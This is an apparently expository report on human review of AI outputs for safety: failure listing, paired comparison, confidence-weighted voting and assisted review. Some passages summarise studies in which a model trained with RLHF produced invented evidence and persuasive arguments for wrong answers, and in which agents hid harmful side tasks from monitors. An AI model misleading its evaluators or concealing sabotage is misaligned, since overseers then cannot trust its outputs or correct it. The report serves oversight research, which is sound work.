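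Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training.

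The students also tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, so its programs looked sounder than they were. This is the best evidence here for the worry about failure listing, because the students were searching for faults, though they did not write lists. None of the reviewers compared two outputs.

The reading task mainly tested outputs that were too long to read. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers. A reviewer with enough time could presumably have resisted many of the arguments, but not arguments about a subject they didn't understand.

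#### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the reading model. The training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the story. Because the reading model could not learn to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded correct. In the programming task, text was also cut from about a third of the problems.

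Chandna and colleagues then retrained a reading model with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their own check doesn't support that. In the original set-up, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the smaller changes must explain part of the difference.

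Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for reviewers, because people with a real incentive to be accurate accepted more of the models' wrong answers, however the models came to write so persuasively. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human experiment, so the false-positive rates still come from a single study of 45 people. The reviewers in that study were also judging correctness rather than safety, for example whether an answer about a story was right.

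### Specialists who disagree

Specialists recruited to judge outputs on a hard subject may agree little, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals for safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. They saw three proposals at a time, all answering the same question, and had about six minutes for each. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

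Baig and colleagues inferred the researchers' choices between proposals from their scores, as Shah and colleagues did with circles and spelling mistakes. They then checked how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. Leaving out ties, random answers would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
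|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues say that discussion, combined with keeping only strong-confidence judgements, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. This is accurate but makes discussion look more effective than it was. Across all judgements, agreement with the other pair fell slightly after discussion, to the level of chance. It rose only among strong-confidence judgements, and there were so few of these after discussion (65 of 353) that the rise could be due to chance.

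The final set of 92 comparisons is more reliable because it includes only those where a researcher had strong confidence in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. The estimated agreement of 77% comes from drawing a score for each proposal separately, so the two scores sometimes came from different people. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

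A team that reviews unfamiliar outputs can't restrict itself to clear cases, so the figures near 50% may be closer to what it should expect. They could also be too pessimistic, because three proposals by one AI model on one question are probably similar in quality, and the researchers were judging which research was most worthwhile, a less well-defined question than whether a taper is dangerous. Some disagreements had a simple cause, such as a researcher misreading the text, and discussion can correct those with little effort.

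The reviewer's confidence was the most useful thing the form recorded. A developer could ask for a confidence rating after every comparison and send the low-confidence comparisons to someone else. But this would not have helped the reviewers in the reading task, because training increased the number of wrong answers they accepted with complete confidence.

AI judges are not yet a substitute for human judges. The best one Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and most of the others did no better than chance.

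### Help from an AI model

An AI model might be more useful as an assistant, particularly if it makes different mistakes from people. Researchers call this complementarity. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions concerned facts or bias, and others asked whether an AI system was lying, planning something unsafe or secretly sabotaging its task.

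The most common answer among three workers was right on 62.5% of questions, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of questions the workers were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

Some of that 12.7% must be luck, because on a yes/no question a coin toss would correct half of a model's errors. This shows in the questions based on SHADE-Arena, a set of long, technical records in which an AI agent may be hiding a harmful side task. On 105 of these records, the workers were right 61.0% of the time and another model, Qwen, 63.8%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would give 83.8%. Doing the same with Qwen and a coin would give 63.8% + (½ × 36.2%) = 81.9%, so the workers added very little real information about these records.

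They did much better on detailed unsafe plans from a set of tasks for robots, correctly judging 89.7% without help. How well people can judge depends heavily on the output. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, is therefore too sweeping in claiming that as AI overtakes people in many fields, those who give feedback can no longer evaluate whether outputs are correct, helpful or safe. But the near-equal totals for people and Sonnet don't show that people keep up with AI in general, because Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a model scored 70% or more.

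#### Assistance that spreads the model's errors

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of helping workers. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the worker.

| Type of help | Questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
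| Suggested answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Suggested answers | Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions | Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much worse at correcting the model's mistakes, which is the main reason to have a human reviewer. On the unsafe robot plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions. Seeing several options didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer about possible lies was wrong but the right one was also on the screen, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

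Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned workers at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. Developers should still take the fall seriously because it is large and similar for both kinds of help.

Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards didn't work either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

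Splitting a long record into smaller questions can also cause reviewers to miss problems. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Xu and others in which this kind of help completely failed to detect deception, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. In the taper example, "Did the system contact the pharmacy on time?" and "Did it update the calendar?" could both have reassuring answers even if the doses were wrong.

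Showing evidence without a verdict looks more promising. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and others in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. For the 4,000 actions, an assistant could pick out every one that changed a dose or sent information to a third party, without calling any safe. The reviewer might then read 60 actions instead of 4,000. They should also read a random sample of the rest, in case the assistant missed any.

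### Looking for failures by using the system

Reviewers of an unfamiliar output can look for failures by trying the system themselves, if they have access to it, instead of having to imagine them. In *Beat the Machine*, an experiment from the 2010s, Attenberg and colleagues asked people to find examples that an AI system for detecting hate speech would get wrong. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) report in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* that people quickly found websites the system misclassified, and that the experiment was the first to show that people could search for AI failures effectively.

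This task differs from listing failures in advance because the participants could check each idea against the system. They didn't need to know beforehand what kinds of failure it had. They could test each guess, so they lost little by trying a far-fetched one, and a surprising success could lead them to others like it.

Cabrera and colleagues collected descriptions of failures that had already happened. Their main example was a system that detects, with over 99% accuracy, whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. Online workers looked at its mistakes and wrote a sentence about what might have caused each one. The researchers had also tried one-word tags, but these lost too much detail. A single report is weak evidence of a pattern because the error may be a one-off. Ten AI practitioners therefore used a visual tool to group similar reports and gather more evidence for the patterns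 they suspected. They found consistent failures, and retraining the system on more data of those kinds improved it.

Reports from people who use a system in daily life can reveal failures that are missing from its test data, because users get into situations that no test designer thought of. Cabrera and colleagues argue this convincingly, though their own reports came from paid workers looking at photographs. They also found that the method suits only systems whose inputs people understand and whose outputs they can see directly, such as one that detects whether a face has glasses on it.

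A developer could test the standing order by building a dummy pharmacy and asking volunteers to make the order go wrong. One might well discover that cancelling the order in the app doesn't cancel it at the pharmacy. But volunteers doing the same exercise would probably miss the false reassurance about the heart medicine, because they would have no way of knowing it was false.

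## Combining the two tasks and testing which works better

A team with many outputs to review can use both failure listing and paired comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest using written criteria to guide comparisons rather than to produce scores, and the team can draw these criteria from reviewers' lists of failures. No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence below, so the evidence for it comes from experiments on its parts.

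### A combined procedure

1. Five reviewers, working alone, list failures for about 40 outputs.
2. The organiser merges their lists into a one-page guide.
3. Other reviewers compare pairs of outputs with the guide beside them.
4. After each comparison, they answer yes or no for each output: "Is this acceptable?"
5. A few days later, they judge some of the pairs again.

A mistake in one step can carry over to the next. If all 40 outputs in the sample are chat replies, the guide won't cover standing orders that the user can't cancel. The organiser should therefore pick the sample for variety, not at random.

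Merging reviewers' lists into a short guide can lose the worst failures if it drops entries that only one reviewer mentioned. The guide has to leave something out, but severity is a better reason to keep an entry than the number of reviewers who thought of it. For example, if only one reviewer in five knows that halving a slow-release tablet is dangerous, that entry still belongs in the guide.

Reviewers also need practice with the guide. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, five dental clinicians rated 150 chatbot answers about mouth ulcers. They first received a manual, a checklist for each question and worked examples, then practised on answers with faults such as inappropriate reassurance. Practice helps reviewers apply a guide consistently, but it can raise agreement even when the guide omits something important.

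#### The guide narrows attention

The greatest risk comes when reviewers compare outputs with the guide in front of them. Yang and colleagues warn that fixed criteria can make reviewers miss qualities that whoever wrote the criteria did not anticipate, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that reviewers will hardly notice what the criteria leave out.

A guide can do this damage even while raising the total number of failures that reviewers notice. Suppose reviewers without a guide notice half of 20 planted failures. If a guide lists 12 of the 20, reviewers who use it might notice 80% of those 12 but only 20% of the other 8. The total would rise from 10 to about 11, while the number of unlisted failures they notice would fall from 4 to fewer than 2.

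The team can plant some failures that aren't in the guide and have a fifth of the reviewers work without it. If those reviewers catch more of the unlisted failures than the reviewers who use the guide, the guide is narrowing attention. It may also help if, before opening the guide, everyone writes down the worst thing either output could cause.

A shorter guide is easier to use. In *PADMÉ* (2026), six software engineers and computer scientists saw a single criterion on the screen while they compared records of AI agents, picked one record and rated their confidence. A reviewer given a page of 12 failures has much more to do, and may check the first few and skim the rest.

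#### After the comparison

A two-week taper may look acceptable to a reviewer who has just seen it beside "stop tomorrow". Anchor outputs help keep reviewers' standards steady. The team can also show some outputs alone to reviewers who haven't seen the pairs, and check whether they accept the same share as those who have.

The guide may change between a reviewer's first judgment and the repeat. If the team adds slow-release tablets to it in the second week, a reviewer who then rejects a reply they had accepted has learned something, so the change doesn't show that they're unreliable. Reviewers should do the repeats with the original guide, then use the new one to recheck any outputs that could contain the added failure.

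### Pooling the reviewers' answers

AISI asks whether developers could align AI systems better by giving more weight to confident judgements, pooling several people's judgements, or letting people discuss an output before they rate it. Recent experiments give partial answers, but they mostly measure the accuracy of the judgements rather than the behaviour of AI systems trained on them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In the main experiments, participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which one AI model defended each statement, and chose again. The researchers then combined the answers into group decisions.

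| Method | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Carro and colleagues highlight weighted voting as the most accurate method for people, but nearly all of the improvement came from reading the debate. Individual participants were right about 61% of the time after reading it, and a plain vote added very little. Weighting votes by confidence added 2.8 percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with 72 group decisions, so weighting would have corrected a net two of them.

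Confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. A threshold of 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the answers. A safety team could accept the confident judgements, with spot checks in case reviewers are confidently wrong, and send the rest to a specialist.

#### Why a majority vote helps less than expected

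Voting improved accuracy more in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Online workers fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Taking the majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% for single ratings to 80.6%.

If the workers had made independent mistakes and every sentence had been equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The gap suggests that the workers often made mistakes on the same sentences.

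#### How to weight by confidence

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, describe the best way to combine votes when reviewers judge independently and their confidence is accurate. Each vote gets the weight

w = ln(c / (1 − c))

where c is the reviewer's stated probability of being right. The side with the larger total weight wins. Suppose a pharmacist is 90% sure that reply A is safer, and two other reviewers are each 60% sure that it is reply B. The pharmacist's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, so A wins, with a combined probability of 80%.

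Meyen and colleagues tested the method on seven groups of three students, who guessed from a rapid series of coloured disks whether a coin was fair. Weighted votes were right 76.2% of the time and plain majority votes 66.7%. The advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers designed half of the trials so that the two methods should disagree. Each student also saw different disks, so their evidence was independent, unlike that of reviewers who all read the same misleading reply.

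The formula can give the wrong answer when reviewers overstate their confidence. One reviewer who claims to be 99% sure outweighs five who disagree with them and are each 70% sure. The team should use planted failures to measure how often each reviewer is right when they claim to be 90% sure, and put that figure in the formula instead of the claimed 90%.

Training methods that use confidence do not yet answer AISI's question. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) weights comparisons by an AI annotator's confidence, not a person's. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses human judgements, estimating each annotator's reliability and giving less weight to comparisons on which annotators disagree. This could work well for ordinary preferences, but in a safety review it could reduce the influence of the only person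 who spotted a lethal fault.

#### Answer first, discuss later

Some of Carro's participants discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people to estimate numbers such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual answers. One or two group answers were no more accurate than the separate answers of 5 or 10 people, so the benefit depended on combining several groups.

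Discussion increased agreement within each group but reduced it between groups, so agreement after a discussion is poor evidence of reliability. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, describe the same pattern in earlier studies of scientific peer review, where discussion raised agreement within panels, but agreement between separate panels judging the same work did not improve and often fell.

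In a trial covering 1,544 conference papers and 2,797 reviewers, researchers encouraged either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to speak first in the discussion. They found no evidence that this affected the decision on the paper. The reviewers had all written their own reviews before the discussion, which may have kept them from following the first speaker.

Discussion probably helps most when people have different information. Meyen's students, who had each seen evidence the others had not, did as well by talking as the weighted vote did. A pharmacist and a bus driver may gain more from talking about a taper than two pharmacists would. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports something similar with AI models. Groups of three different models judged sabotage by AI agents more accurately after a discussion. On two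 other tasks, groups of copies of one model gained nothing.

Reviewers should therefore record their answers before they talk, and the organiser should keep those answers. Reviewers can save time by discussing only the outputs they disagree on, but then they won't discuss outputs on which they all made the same mistake. The raters in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used this method, and met only about items on which their ratings differed by at least two points.

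### What a small review costs

A small review might take about 68 hours of people's time.

| Stage | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| List failures | 5 reviewers × 40 outputs × 10 minutes | 33 |
| Write the guide | 2 people × 4 hours | 8 |
| Compare | 600 pairs × 1.9 minutes | 19 |
| Accept or reject | 1,200 answers × 15 seconds | 5 |
| Repeat | 60 pairs, with both questions | 2 |

The 1.9 minutes is the median time lawyers took to compare legal work in JudgmentBench. The other figures, including the 10 minutes, are assumptions, and a team should replace them with times from its own pilot.

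Even 19 hours is probably too low, because a few slow judgements add a lot to the total. The lawyers' total time for scoring and comparing was about 45% higher than an estimate based on the two median times. If the times for comparisons alone were equally uneven, 600 comparisons would take about 27 hours.

By Lee's rule of thumb, 600 independent, decisive comparisons between two systems are enough to detect a true win rate of about 57%. Splitting them among 20 pairs of individual outputs leaves 30 comparisons per pair, which is enough to detect only a win rate of about 80% or higher.

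To learn which system is safer, a team should usually collect a few judgments on each of many different pairs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used online workers to evaluate explanations of what parts of an AI model respond to, and found that one or two raters per item was best for most budgets. Failure listing, by contrast, requires several independent lists for the same output so that the team can estimate how many failures are missing.

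AISI also asks whether reviewers should have more time to reflect, which would mean judging fewer outputs. It cites research suggesting that people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. That makes sense when one wrong answer does little harm. In a safety review, a better rule might be to stop after five minutes and pass the pair to a specialist.

The budget should also allow for reviewers getting bored. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities and a chance to exchange views with colleagues, both of which would add little to the budget.

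### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to paired comparison, failure listing, or listing followed by comparison. All reviewers would then decide whether to accept or reject the same target output.

A test could compare three groups. The first picks the safer of two outputs, the second lists failures for one of them (the target), and the third does both. All three groups should see the two outputs side by side, since otherwise the comparison group would have the advantage of a second output. Everyone has up to ten minutes, and the researchers measure correct decisions per output and per hour.

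Specialists would prepare two versions of each target, one safe and one with a planted failure. Each reviewer would see only one version. The output beside it should be safe half the time, whichever version the reviewer gets, so that reviewers can't use its quality to infer whether the target is safe. Half of the targets should be familiar, such as chat replies, and half unfamiliar, such as standing orders to a pharmacy. Some planted failures should be visible in the text, such as a wrong dose, while others should require reviewers to imagine later events, such as a user waiting eight months for an appointment.

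The researchers should report missed failures and false alarms separately. A reviewer who rejects every output catches every planted failure and judges half of the targets correctly. Listing failures could push people toward rejecting more outputs, because almost any output looks worse after ten minutes of imagining how it could fail. Reviewers should also name the fault when they reject an output, to show whether they rejected it for the right reason.

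#### How many reviewers it needs

Suppose one task leads to 60% correct decisions and another to 75%. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.15² ≈ 150

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct decisions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

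Ten judgements by one reviewer are less informative than ten by different people, because a careful reviewer tends to be right repeatedly. If each reviewer makes m judgements with a correlation of ρ between them, researchers must multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises n from 150 to 285.

| Correlation | Judgements per group | Reviewers per group |
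|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 15 |
| 0.07 | 245 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 285 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 420 | 42 |

The 0.1 is an assumption. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.07 between judgements by the same participant, but in a different task. A pilot would give a better estimate.

With 29 reviewers in each of three groups, the experiment would take up to 145 hours of reviewing, about twice as long as the small review above. That is little time for a question that affects how developers use thousands of hours of human judgement.

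Some questions would need more judgements. Comparing all three groups with each other, with the usual correction for making three tests, needs about 380 judgements per group instead of 285. Separate results for familiar and unfamiliar outputs need the full number for each kind. Showing that the better task depends on familiarity would take about four times the original total if the advantage differed by 15 points between the two kinds. The researchers should also draw the targets from a large pool, since a result from the same ten outputs might not hold for others.

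### Signs of trouble

A team can't wait for this experiment before reviewing its next system, but it can watch for problems in its own data.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement, but missed planted failures | A shared blind spot, a misleading cue such as length, or a narrow guide | Whether the missed failures are in the guide, and whether a specialist catches them |
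| Many ties | Similar outputs, two unsafe outputs, or reviewers who can't tell | The yes/no answers and the confidence ratings |
| Lists that stop growing | Good coverage, or reviewers who all think alike | Whether someone from another background adds anything |
| Many safe outputs rejected | A vague guide, an alarming question, or a real fault in a "safe" output | The reasons that reviewers give |

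The most serious of these is high agreement among reviewers who miss failures, because the usual reliability figures still look good. Reading the reviewers' reasons may not reveal the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates that exploited cognitive biases. They tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, but no type of reasoning protected them from the bias.

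Recruiting some AI sceptics may help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected data that an AI system had extracted from tables of emissions. Those who liked AI less corrected more of its errors. Requiring people to supply a correction also raised accuracy, but only from 66% to 68%.

When there are many ties, the yes/no answers often show why. If reviewers accept both outputs with high confidence, the systems may be equally safe. If they reject both, neither system is ready. If their confidence is low, they may need expert help, and collecting more of their judgements would waste money.

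A failure list that has stopped growing is a good sign only if the reviewers are varied, and capture-recapture estimates also depend on varied reviewers. Steady safety scores aren't reassuring either. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), on using AI agents as evaluators, treats scoring a system and discovering its problems as separate tasks, because a quality score doesn't show which problems the system has.

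False alarms quickly become a burden when nearly all outputs are safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and reviewers catch 8 of them but also reject 10% of the safe ones. They will reject 107 outputs, of which 99 are safe. Whoever checks the rejections will find a real problem in about one of every 13, and may soon stop looking carefully.
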